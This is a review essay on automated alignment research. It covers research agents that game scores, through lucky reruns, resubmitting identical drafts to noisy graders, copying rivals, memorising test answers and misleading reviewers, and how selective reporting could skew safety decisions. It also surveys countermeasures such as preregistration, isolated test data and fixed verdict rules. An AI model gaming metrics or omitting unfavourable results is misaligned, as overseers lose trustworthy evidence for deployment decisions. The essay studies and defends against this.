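Reruns are especially easy to miss because the same action can be good practice. The code may be identical whether an agent retrains a model to check a surprising result or does so hoping for a luckier score and a higher place on the leaderboard. The monitor could tell these cases apart partly because agents wrote down their reasons. An agent that gave no reason, or a respectable one, would have been harder to catch. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not strongly trying to evade detection, though in eight of the 39 cases agents had tried to mislead the reviewer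 that approved their plans.

An agent can also get another chance at a lucky result without repeating a method exactly. It can change a setting that hardly matters and submit the variant as a new method. Many of the 1,601 methods were very similar. On sycophancy, for example, 98 percent used the same basic approach of training the model on its own better answers. Most of this was probably ordinary tuning, but it is hard to tell from the logs whether an agent changed a setting for a good reason or in the hope of a lucky result.

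However, some of the 26 reruns may not count as cheating. The monitor's instructions listed picking the best of many seeds as a violation, but the hard rules in the agents' own briefing, as the appendix summarises them, did not mention reruns. Those rules covered benchmark data, outside models, the training budget and submitting one model at a time. An agent could have obeyed all of them and still appeared among the 39. The log also contained all of its submissions, so it had not concealed the reruns.

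The rate may be low partly because reruns took time away from new methods. A team had at most 240 agent-hours for about 160 methods, or an hour and a half for each. An agent that reran an old method had less time to try new ones, which were producing real gains. The 2.4 percent therefore fairly describes agents working under close supervision on problems they could solve, but it would be a poor guide to what the same agents do when reruns are quick and real progress is difficult.

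Cheating also takes other forms when agents have more freedom. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours to train a model for a benchmark. If a judging model catches the agent cheating, the agent receives the untrained model's score. Prasad and colleagues report that the cheating included training on the test set and downloading a model someone else had already tuned.

### Agents that resubmitted the same work

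Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies of teams of four to six Claude agents. The agents submitted findings as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, and a typical run produced a couple of hundred of them in about 16 hours. The harness scored each one on data that Arcadia calls held-out and posted the result to a leaderboard. Because the agents received a score after every submission, that data could not serve as an independent check on the final result.

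In the first case, the agents had to teach a model invented groups of concepts, such as red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could supply the missing ones when it saw only some. Scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and worked directly against the scoring data. A third decided that the scores were mostly noise and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It said it was treating them as independent draws because only its highest score would count.

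A monitor could easily miss this disguised rerun because each submission had slightly different settings. The rerun did little harm, since the run as a whole still produced useful work, but the researcher had not noticed it despite knowing the task well.

The third case went much worse. Arcadia asked the agents to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread through the AI safety community, and a panel of language models graded the drafts. The agents soon found that the grades were unreliable. One noted that the same content had scored 5.75 and 3.0. All of them ended up resubmitting the same text until it got a high grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

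Of the behaviour in the three records, having an identical text graded again comes closest to rescuing a null result, because any improvement in the grade was luck. The agents in Anthropic's projects, by contrast, had mostly found methods that worked, so their reruns exaggerated real gains.

Arcadia repeated the run with a different Claude model, a different number of agents and more time. The new agents behaved the same way, and one described resubmitting an identical draft as "a near-zero-downside probe". This makes it less likely that the first run was a fluke. But Arcadia notes that the task may have encouraged misconduct. It fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for evidence on only one side, so the agents may have inferred that nobody cared much about accuracy.

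### Asking agents what they are doing

Arcadia found much of this behaviour by questioning the agents partway through their runs. Researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was at that moment, and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition, leaderboard or single winner. A judging model then compared the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researchers had wanted, and rated the agent from 0 (optimising only for the measurement) to 100 (optimising only for the intended outcome).

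The questions go only to a copy of the agent, so the original carries on undisturbed. Researchers can also ask the questions after a run ends. In the first case study, they used drops in the rating to find the agents that had misbehaved. The agent that was submitting near-duplicates said openly that it aimed to maximise its best score and would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

The questions also revealed good work that people had overlooked. The researcher had written off the repeat of the blog-post run entirely, but the ratings showed periods in which agents had gathered new data or used outside models to test their claims. A researcher who already has an opinion about a run tends to search the log for evidence that confirms it, and a couple of hundred submissions in increasingly obscure jargon contain enough material to support almost any impression.

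However, an agent's answers are weak evidence on their own. Arcadia warns that a model can lie. Even an honest answer about what it would do without a leaderboard is a prediction, which can be tested by removing the leaderboard. The wording of that question also hints that competition might be distorting the agent's behaviour, which could prompt a model to agree. Arcadia has not published how often the ratings miss misconduct or raise a false alarm.

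The method is most useful for deciding which parts of a long log to read. The agent's claim that it was collecting lucky draws is convincing because the log contains more than ten nearly identical submissions. If an agent gave a reassuring answer in the middle of such a series, researchers should give the submissions more weight than the answer.

### When the score and the purpose conflict

Arcadia's researchers noticed the repeated submissions in the blog-post run and tried three times to stop them. First, they left comments asking the agents to try something new. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, but went back to resubmitting when that did not raise the score. The researchers then changed how the harness weighted the grades. The agents worked out that half of the score now came from a debate between models, ran their own debates, found the results noisy and went back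 to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft one of them had been writing. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it.

The original prompt told the agents to maximise the score, and Arcadia concludes that they put this order above the later requests to do good science. The behaviour fits that reading, but the requests were also weaker because they came as comments on submissions, which an agent might not treat as instructions from the person in charge. The leaderboard also continued to reward the best draw. Arcadia did not rewrite the original prompt or turn off the ranking during the run, so it is unclear whether the agents would have stopped if it had done either.

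One episode suggests that an agent's behaviour depended more on what had just happened to it than on any settled preference for cheating. During the repeat run, an agent restarted with a fresh context, so it could no longer see its earlier conversation. It stopped resubmitting rivals' work and began doing real research, collecting and analysing posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. When it later lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. The model and task stayed the same throughout. This is a single case, but a developer could easily test the explanation by restarting agents at random times.

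Arcadia's second case study was the most successful. The agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make it survive further training. Their first methods already reached the top score, so they could gain nothing by repeating them. This early problem proved useful, as the agents independently devised harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A repeat run with one fewer agent went much the same way.

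Arcadia thinks the agents pursued the task's purpose because they could no longer pursue the score. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the backdoor task had a much clearer standard of success than a persuasive blog post. Letting agents design their own tests also risks outcome switching, because an agent could discard the tests its method fails and report the ones it passes.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), a project outside alignment research, compared Claude Code and Codex on the same task. Each agent wrote software that uses an imperfect transcript to identify which Quran verses a person recited. Each had three runs and kept any change that lowered an error score on 258 recordings. Claude Code stopped early with short, general programs and an average error of 0.078. Codex reached 0.007, largely by writing the answers to individual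 recordings into its code. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then ran the experiment again with a held-out test set. They told both agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers when they made mistakes, and kept the runs separate. Codex, which had earlier gamed the score by memorising answers, no longer did so. On the new test, its programs were better than Claude Code's at finding and separating verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121, though it made one serious mistake when it failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation. The researchers made all four changes at once, so it is unclear which one stopped the memorising.

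### Noisy scores, cheap retries and a visible ranking

In all three alignment records, agents faced a noisy score and could easily try again. Chen and colleagues, like Arcadia, also showed their agents a leaderboard that rewarded the best result. Wen and colleagues describe a forum for sharing findings but no ranking, though their agents were also trying to reach the highest score. A rerun is worthwhile when the score is noisy, retries are easy and the best result is rewarded. If the score had no noise, resubmitting the same work would give the same result. If each attempt took a week, an agent would do better to spend it on a new idea. If the leaderboard averaged every score for the same method, a rerun would be as likely to lower an agent's place as to raise it. When only the best score counts, an identical submission has about an even chance of beating the first one and can't lower the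 agent's best score.

A ranking can also hide reruns. Arcadia's agents were open about theirs, and one labelled a submission "Roll 3". Anyone who read the log could see the whole series of attempts. But the harness reported the results selectively. Its leaderboard showed only the highest score, so a person who relied on it would have seen steady progress.

Agents can use reruns honestly under similar conditions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 a one-sentence goal, to raise a small model's score on six tests as high as possible. This was close to the order Arcadia's agents had received. Over 104 hours, the team ran 255 full evaluations. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was 0.4 points and the largest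 was 1.1.

That small correction changed the main result. The agents' highest single score was 66.9, above the 66.4 of the version released by the model's developer. The model they submitted averaged 66.1 over three evaluations, slightly below the released version. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the two models were about equally good on these tests. Zhou and colleagues reported the average. A later measurement with longer answers put the agents' model slightly ahead, but again by less than the margin of error.

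| Record | Noise in the score | Cost of another try | What counted | What agents did with reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Varied with the seed | Under two hours of training; unlimited scoring | Highest recovered gap | At least one bred new models from the luckiest seeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Varied between scorings of the same model | Up to an hour and a half per method | Place on the leaderboard | 26 known attempts to get a lucky score |
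| Arcadia's blog-post run | The same text scored 3.0 and 5.75 | Submitting the same file again | Best grade | All agents converged on resubmitting |
| Zhou and colleagues | First scores 0.4 points too high on average | A 26-minute evaluation | The team's final model | Checked 23 of their best models |

Several differences could explain why the agents in *Athanor* behaved better. They ran on a newer model, the noise was small compared with the gains still available, and they knew from the first day that the result would belong to the team rather than to any individual. Wanting the team to submit the best model gives an agent a reason to find out which one is best, which it would have reason to avoid if it were defending first place against its colleagues. All of these conditions differed from Arcadia's at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

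A harness can also decide whether a result counts as an improvement, instead of leaving that to the agent. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which searches for ways to control spacecraft and other vehicles, first runs one fixed method with several seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. At the end, it reruns the agent's top few candidates with new seeds, in case their earlier scores were lucky, and credits an improvement only if the gain is clearly larger than that variation.

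The system discards any confirmation run whose training error is more than twice that of the original run, so that a shortage of computing power does not distort the comparison. But this rule would also discard a run that failed because the method works only with lucky random seeds, so the report should state how many confirmation runs the system discarded and why.

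## Why selective reporting could mislead a safety decision

A lucky rerun exaggerates one method's score, and a later test can correct the error. Such errors matter more when a developer combines many results from agents to decide whether a new model is safe to deploy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this decision could go badly wrong even if no agent intends harm.

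Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Agents and people study the new model and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer could fail to align the new model but believe it had succeeded. They set aside deliberate sabotage. They also exclude the case where nobody finds a way to align the model, because the developer would then at least know it had failed.

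### From unclear tasks to an overconfident assessment

Some tasks in alignment research have no clear marking scheme. Unlike the validity of a proof, how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one isn't something a computer can check. Such questions are common in alignment because a developer can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. Researchers instead rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model, and judge what the results imply.

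The next premise is that people make systematic errors when judging some of these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible ether. This example shows that experts can share a mistaken belief, but not how often alignment researchers do. Chopra's experiment is more direct evidence of a systematic flaw, since economists rated otherwise identical studies lower when the result was null.

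Agents trained on human approval would learn to produce work that looks right to people, so their remaining errors would tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

The third premise is that these errors are correlated. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and projects share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers are unreliable. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at the same time. Investors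 made a similar mistake before 2008, when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from years of rising house prices.

Finally, alignment lacks the safe feedback that exposes mistakes in most fields. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, contrasts alignment with training an AI to make money. A company can let the AI trade with a virtual wallet, then a real one, and learn from the losses. Developers can't release a misaligned superintelligence and correct its training after the catastrophe.

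If all four premises hold, many papers that look sound could together produce an overconfident assessment. The third premise is the least certain, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors are correlated but do not measure how strongly. In the immigration study, Codex's specifications were much more alike than those of the human teams. This supports the premise for copies of one model, but it is weaker evidence about agents from different companies.

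### Five tests with a shared weakness

Suppose five safety tests each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. If every miss has the same cause, such as the model recognising that it is in a test, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with one test.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If a shared cause defeats all five tests with probability c, and each test otherwise misses the flaw independently with probability m, then

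chance that all five miss = c + (1 − c) × m^5

The table keeps each test's overall miss rate at 20 percent and varies only c. The last column assumes that the model had a 10 percent chance of being flawed before testing and that the tests never flag a sound model.

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | All five tests miss the flaw | Model is flawed, given five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.004% |
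| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |

A 1 percent chance of shared failure makes a joint miss about 30 times as likely. A developer that checked the tests one at a time would not notice the increase, because each test has the same miss rate in every row. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares the failure modes of seven alignment techniques, similarly points out that if all the techniques failed under the same conditions, layering several would be no safer than using one.

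Developers can look for shared weaknesses by running their tests on models with known flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. If five tests each missed 20 percent of these models independently, the chance that even one model escaped all five would be only 2 percent. A few such escapes would therefore be strong evidence of a shared weakness. But if no model escaped, the developer could conclude only that the joint miss rate was probably below about 5 percent, a limit far above the 0.03 percent expected if the tests failed independently.

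### Leaving alarms out of the count

These calculations assume that the developer sees every result. Suppose instead that an agent runs many independent tests on the model, reports five passes and leaves out the rest. The table shows how often a flawed model would pass at least five tests, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Tests the agent ran | Flawed model passes at least five | Model is flawed, given the report |
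|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 37% | 4% |
| 25 | 58% | 6% |
| 50 | 98% | 10% |

If the agent ran 50 tests, the report is almost worthless, and the developer should still put the chance that the model is flawed at roughly the original 10 percent. A developer that thought the agent had run only five tests would put the chance at about one in 28,000. Every pass in the report is real, and this mistake can happen even if the tests share no weakness.

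Omitting a single alarm can also mislead a safety decision. Tests sometimes flag sound models, so an agent may have an honest reason to set an alarm aside. But if a test flags 80 percent of flawed models and 5 percent of sound ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 16. An agent that wrongly blames the alarm on a bug and omits it therefore makes the odds look 16 times too low. Agents running on the same model might also dismiss the same kind of alarm for the same reason, and their omissions would then bias many papers in the same direction.

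Selective reporting could undermine even optimistic safety plans. Bumpers, a plan published by Anthropic, relies on the hypothesis that some known technique could reveal dangerous misalignment before it causes unrecoverable harm. Even if that hypothesis is right, the plan could fail when four techniques find nothing, a fifth finds the problem, and the developer receives a report on only the first four.

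### When finding nothing is good news

Most of the rescues described so far turn an unwelcome null result into a gain. But a developer checking a model for danger hopes to find no problem, so a null result is welcome and the temptation is to accept a weak test. This is an inference from the incentives, not an experimental finding, but agents that already treat weak nulls as proof of no effect seem likely to accept weak safety tests too.

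Suppose the training method in the honesty experiment lowers honesty from 60 to 55 percent. A test with 500 questions for each model would detect a significant drop about 36 percent of the time, but one with 50 questions would detect it only about 7 percent of the time. The smaller test is cheaper and more likely to show no significant drop, which is the result the developer wants.

The usual statistical safeguards do little to prevent missed dangers. The 5 percent threshold limits only false alarms, and a Bonferroni correction for twenty tests would cut the chance of detecting the drop in the 500-question test from 36 to 8 percent. Unreported reruns can also hide a real flaw. If a test catches a flaw 80 percent of the time and an agent repeats it after each alarm, the flawed model has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

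A developer can change this incentive by passing a method only if the 95 percent confidence interval rules out a drop in honesty of 5 points or more, rather than passing it unless the test shows harm. A method that lowered honesty by 5 points would then pass about 2.5 percent of the time. A harmless method would pass about 36 percent of the time with 500 questions per model and 80 percent with 1,500, so anyone hoping for a pass would have a reason to run the larger test. Chen and colleagues used the more lenient rule in their check for side effects.

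The pressure depends on what the person or harness rewards. An agent rewarded for the number of dangers it finds would have a reason to exaggerate them.

### Keeping agents to tasks with a score

Chen and colleagues reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues. They consider their own project comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. The version on Anthropic's blog said more bluntly that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

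Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks much of the field could work this way. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress and suggests writing and refining scoring rules for others, though he concedes that his team has made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers. *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) urges researchers to try turning their problems into scored tasks first. It warns that this invites reward hacking and recommends keeping validation data where the agent can't reach it.

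A score removes some human judgement from the marking, but people still have to choose what to measure. The marking is not always objective either, since some of Chen's benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that unknown failures have no benchmark. When their agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so using a varied set mattered. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, considers turning vague concerns into precise questions the main bottleneck in alignment research. If that is right, scored tasks automate the part of the research that was already easier.

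One of Chen's experiments closely resembles the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The audit covered ten known kinds of failure, so someone would still have to judge what the score implies about other failures before using it to decide whether to deploy.

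Critics have also questioned whether researchers can find good metrics. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes judging auditing tools by how much they help an agent uncover flaws in a standard set of test models. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead researchers. Marks agreed about bad metrics but defended this one. Ryan Greenblatt supported the proposal but worried that the test models would not resemble the most dangerous cases, since current models are unreliable at concealing secret aims. *AuditBench* has since provided more test models, but having more of them does not resolve Greenblatt's concern.

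A broader version of this reply would let agents do any alignment research that resembles normal science. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that humanity has a good record of evaluating such work, and would later use the agents' help with conceptual questions, which are harder to evaluate. The record of human science in trials and surveys is less encouraging about individual papers. Science has often corrected its errors eventually, but a deployment decision may have to be made before that happens.

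### Training on easier tasks

Another reply is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that skills will carry over if agents are trained on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks. Models already write well, for instance, although no formula defines good writing.

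Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can reliably recognise good writing, so developers can train for it directly. Success at writing is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly. In their example, a developer trains an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a better test. If the existing tests miss a kind of dishonesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and design a test that also misses it.

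Transfer might still work, and developers can partly test it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can mark but non-experts can't, or research problems that people solved after the agent's training data ended. An agent that did well on these would deserve more trust. But it would be hard to tell whether it does as well on problems that nobody can mark, because there are no known answers to check against.

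### Breaking judgements into parts

People could also split a difficult judgement into smaller questions and check each one. One such method is debate, in which two agents argue about a claim until a person needs to settle only a single point. Geoffrey Irving helped propose debate in 2018 and also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, so the criticism here comes partly from one of the method's inventors.

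The paper raises two problems with splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions. The first is that some of those questions will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, though splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The second, harder problem is combining the answers. A chain of logical steps holds if every step does, but a safety assessment combines probabilities, so a person could judge all five tests correctly and still wrongly multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

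Selective reporting is also hard to detect, because people can check only the parts they receive. If an agent leaves out a test that raised an alarm, everything else in its case may be correct. Debate could help if the opposing agent can read the full run log and has a reason to mention the missing test. An opponent that sees only the finished report would find the omission about as hard to notice as the person judging it would.

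Leike's more practical safeguard is to have models replicate the most interesting results many times. He also expects people to be able to read and understand a human-level agent's work. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while closely related models may repeat the same ones. In the formula above, more replications by the same model would reduce m^5 but leave c unchanged. The commenter added that research involves judgement calls throughout, even in choosing what to plot, so people can't simply pick them out and check them.

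Some critics think that Bowkis and colleagues overstate the risk of overconfidence. They expect people to notice that agents' papers are unreliable and give all of them less weight, which would mainly lead to wasted research rather than a disastrous decision. That is plausible for a cautious developer, who could count all the passes in the five-test example as a single pass. The estimated chance of a flaw would then be 2 percent instead of 0.004 percent, which is safer but loses most of the benefit of running five tests. But a developer that doesn't know how many tests the agent ran can't tell how much less weight to give the results. If the agent ran 50 tests and reported five passes, even 2 percent would be about five times too low.

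## Committing to a plan before the results

A developer who can't tell how many tests an agent ran can try to count them afterwards, or can decide in advance which test will settle the question. Preregistration is a way to decide in advance, but in human science it depends on researchers registering before they look at the data. Research agents run in software the developer controls, so the developer can enforce that order by having the harness withhold test data or scores until the agent has filed a plan it can no longer change. Some of these safeguards have already been used in large projects, while others are only proposals.

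### Papers without results

When Chen and colleagues had agents fix ten alignment problems, the agent wrote a short paper on each method before training a model. The paper gave the motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data or help from larger models. Another compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covered only that exact code, and the scoring program would not score anything unapproved. The harness then froze the text and published it beside the score.

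This blocks two of the rescues in the honesty experiment. An agent that finds a gain only on medical questions can't go back and write a theory that predicts one. It also can't get away with training on different data from what the paper describes, provided the monitor notices the mismatch.

Freezing the method did not prevent the 26 reruns found in the later search for cheating, because rerunning a frozen method changes neither the text nor the code. The example paper published by Chen and colleagues gives detailed training settings but does not specify the number of runs or what result would count as failure. A harness could fix this by allowing each frozen paper a fixed number of scored runs and ranking it by their average.

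The procedure has handled 1,601 methods, but nobody has measured what it prevents. Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum, literature review and internet access in turn to see what each contributed, but they did not try removing the frozen papers.

In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) used a simulation without language models to measure the effect of freezing a candidate before opening the evidence. None of the simulated candidates had the required advantage over the existing version, so the test should have passed at most 5 percent of them. When the program froze the candidate first, 0.05 percent passed. When it used the evidence to pick the best-looking of 64 variants and then tested that variant on the same evidence, 3.8 percent passed. Picking the same way but testing on fresh evidence, as a confirmation run does, lowered the rate to 0.06 percent.

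Freezing each candidate doesn't limit how many the agent tries. In another of Guo's simulations, a program that tested 500 useless candidates in a row without correcting for the number of tests adopted at least one of them 99.9 percent of the time.

### Keeping the test out of reach

Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. Agents submitted trained models and received only overall scores. Wen and colleagues had agents submit predictions instead, and some agents worked out test labels from changes in the score. This is much harder when agents must submit a whole model.

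People can also use up a held-out test by basing decisions on its results. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to study further, so only the separate audit could test that choice. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) makes it a rule that once held-out results guide a revision, they are feedback, and the revision needs a new held-out test.

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, the researcher assembled the held-out data only after the agent's search had ended, so the data was not in the agent's workspace during the search. However, it covered 2017 to 2025, and the paper warns that an agent with internet access could download or construct such data itself. Cutting off internet access may do little harm. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they tried it, though they had only one run as evidence.

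None of these projects compared agents with and without isolation. The closest controlled evidence comes from the impossible programming tasks, where hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero.

### Fewer submissions or less feedback

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped agents from fishing for lucky scores only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. This observation comes from one project and lacks rates for different limits, but it is consistent with the mathematics of reruns. Cutting a hundred equally good runs to ten removes 90 percent of the tries but only about 40 percent of the inflation in the best score.

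A harness can instead restrict what each submission reveals. In their work on overfitting, Bertran and colleagues told agents only whether a new model had beaten the best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or better. With so little feedback, the number of histories an agent could have seen is small enough to count, which gives a guaranteed margin of error:

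margin = √( ln(2N / δ) / (2n) )

N is the number of possible histories, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. With the 500 questions of the honesty experiment, the margins would be about 7.5 and 15 points, both too wide to confirm a 5-point gain.

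This is one of the few safeguards here that researchers have tested against an alternative, and it had no downside for the agents. They can still benefit from rerunning training, because the guarantee accounts for chance in the questions but not in the training, so a luckier seed can produce an "improved" verdict as easily as a better method can.

### Fixed rules for the verdict

An agent can follow its plan and still interpret the results generously, as Claude Code did in the immigration study, where its verdicts changed far more than its estimates. Few agents have much to restrain them when they interpret results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents now routinely compute p-values but have no comparable check on whether a test is appropriate, large enough and corrected for repeated tries.

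Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, took the verdict away from the model in brain-imaging research. The agent writes a plan that fixes the effect, its expected direction, the groups, the variables to adjust for and the data for a replication. Before reading any outcome data, the software computes a hash of the plan, a code that changes if anyone alters the text. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks:

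- The result survives correction for every test the agent tried.
- No measured difference between scanners or sites could explain it.
- The study was large enough to detect a modest effect.
- At least 60 percent of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again in separate data.

For the first check, the software counts the tests the agent declared, the tests in the agent's history and the tests the code fitted, then uses the largest count. Declaring too few tests therefore doesn't help the agent unless it can also keep tests out of the other two records.

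Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 deliberately flawed claims. It accepted at most 3 percent of them, and none under its strictest standard, while language-model judges and simpler rules accepted 23 to 38 percent. The judges did worst on claims from studies in which the patients and the healthy group had mostly been scanned at different sites. They accepted most of these claims even though they had evidence of the problem.

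The flaws mostly matched the checks, so a low error rate was unsurprising. A harder test used 19 claims that the scientific literature doesn't support. The strictest standard accepted 11 percent of them and a language-model judge accepted 21 percent, a difference of only two claims. Every method received the same frozen plans, so the experiment is evidence for fixed rules but can't show how much freezing the plans contributed.

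The strictest standard also withheld 59 percent of the claims that the literature supports. Of those, 87 percent had failed to replicate in the second dataset, which could mean that the published effects are weaker than they look or that the dataset was too small to show them.

### When the subject of the experiment is a model

Many alignment experiments resemble psychology experiments with a language model as the participant. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) argues that researchers should register their plans for these experiments in advance, as psychologists do. To show how much freedom researchers have in designing them, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number just seen. Depending on the model, prompt and other settings, the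 results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse.

In the paper's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the retry limit and how they will treat refused answers. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. A plan can have stages if researchers set the rules for moving between them in advance. For example, they might plan to switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90 percent.

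Horton and colleagues doubted that registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need it most because nothing else discourages searching for a result. Vaccaro also rejects the suggestion that publishing code is enough, because the code reproduces only the final version. The hardest objection is that a researcher can explore first and register whatever worked. The template has a field for the pilot history, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. A harness could fill in that field from the run log, which would be more reliable than asking the agent. Nobody has yet tested whether the template changes what researchers report.

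Thomas and colleagues start from the same weakness. Preregistration protects a study because the data don't exist yet, but a released model will answer questions at any time. Their solution is to commit to a model that nobody has released:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. Register it, with rules precise enough for an outsider to decide which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying release.
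4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The team tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 human-written peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. The team ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a p-hack as successful if a configuration pushed the answer at least 3 points towards a false finding. On the next model released, 17 of 23 successful p-hacks failed in the first task and 32 of 44 failed in the second. The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026. Of seven configurations that had worked on the model released before registration, one worked on the first model released after it.

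In the diary task, configurations that had just succeeded crossed the threshold again on the next model 27 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for all usable combinations of model and configuration. Past success therefore gave them almost no advantage, which is what a commitment should achieve. In the review task, the figures were 26 and 12 percent, so some of the bias carried over.

However, the threshold was very low. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses 31 percent of the time. Thomas and colleagues equate a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with a threshold of 59 percent. Only two combinations in the diary task reached that level, and neither did on the next model. The experiment supports the idea behind the protocol but is a poor measure of how much ordinary p-hacking the protocol would stop.

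The drawbacks look small. When the team planted real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The median wait for a new release was about ten days. Waiting alone would not have been enough without the commitment, because at least one configuration still worked on four of the six models released after registration. Someone could still get around the commitment by privately registering many configurations and reporting only the one that survived.

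### Telling agents to look for failure

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a different kind of commitment, in which every claim from an agent's analysis of existing data comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run checks that the result should fail if it is an artefact, and reviewers would use their own agents to test it too. The paper argues that researchers have always known they should do this but preferred to spend the time on writing, and that agents have now made serious checking much quicker.

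The paper doesn't test the proposal. Its vitamin D demonstration suggests that an agent told to refute a claim might manufacture a null result, just as the agent told to find no link did.

More checks also mean more chances for a true claim to fail. If a real effect is put through five independent checks, each with 80 percent power, it will fail at least one of them 67 percent of the time. Requiring a claim to pass every check would therefore discard most true findings. But an agent free to choose its own checks could pick easy ones, much as the agents in *Into the Unknown* often checked their own work leniently.

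*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) gives this idea a statistical basis. In its system, POPPER, agents derive smaller testable predictions from a hypothesis and test them one after another. POPPER combines the evidence into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. It can stop testing and accept the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20, because a false hypothesis has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching that value.

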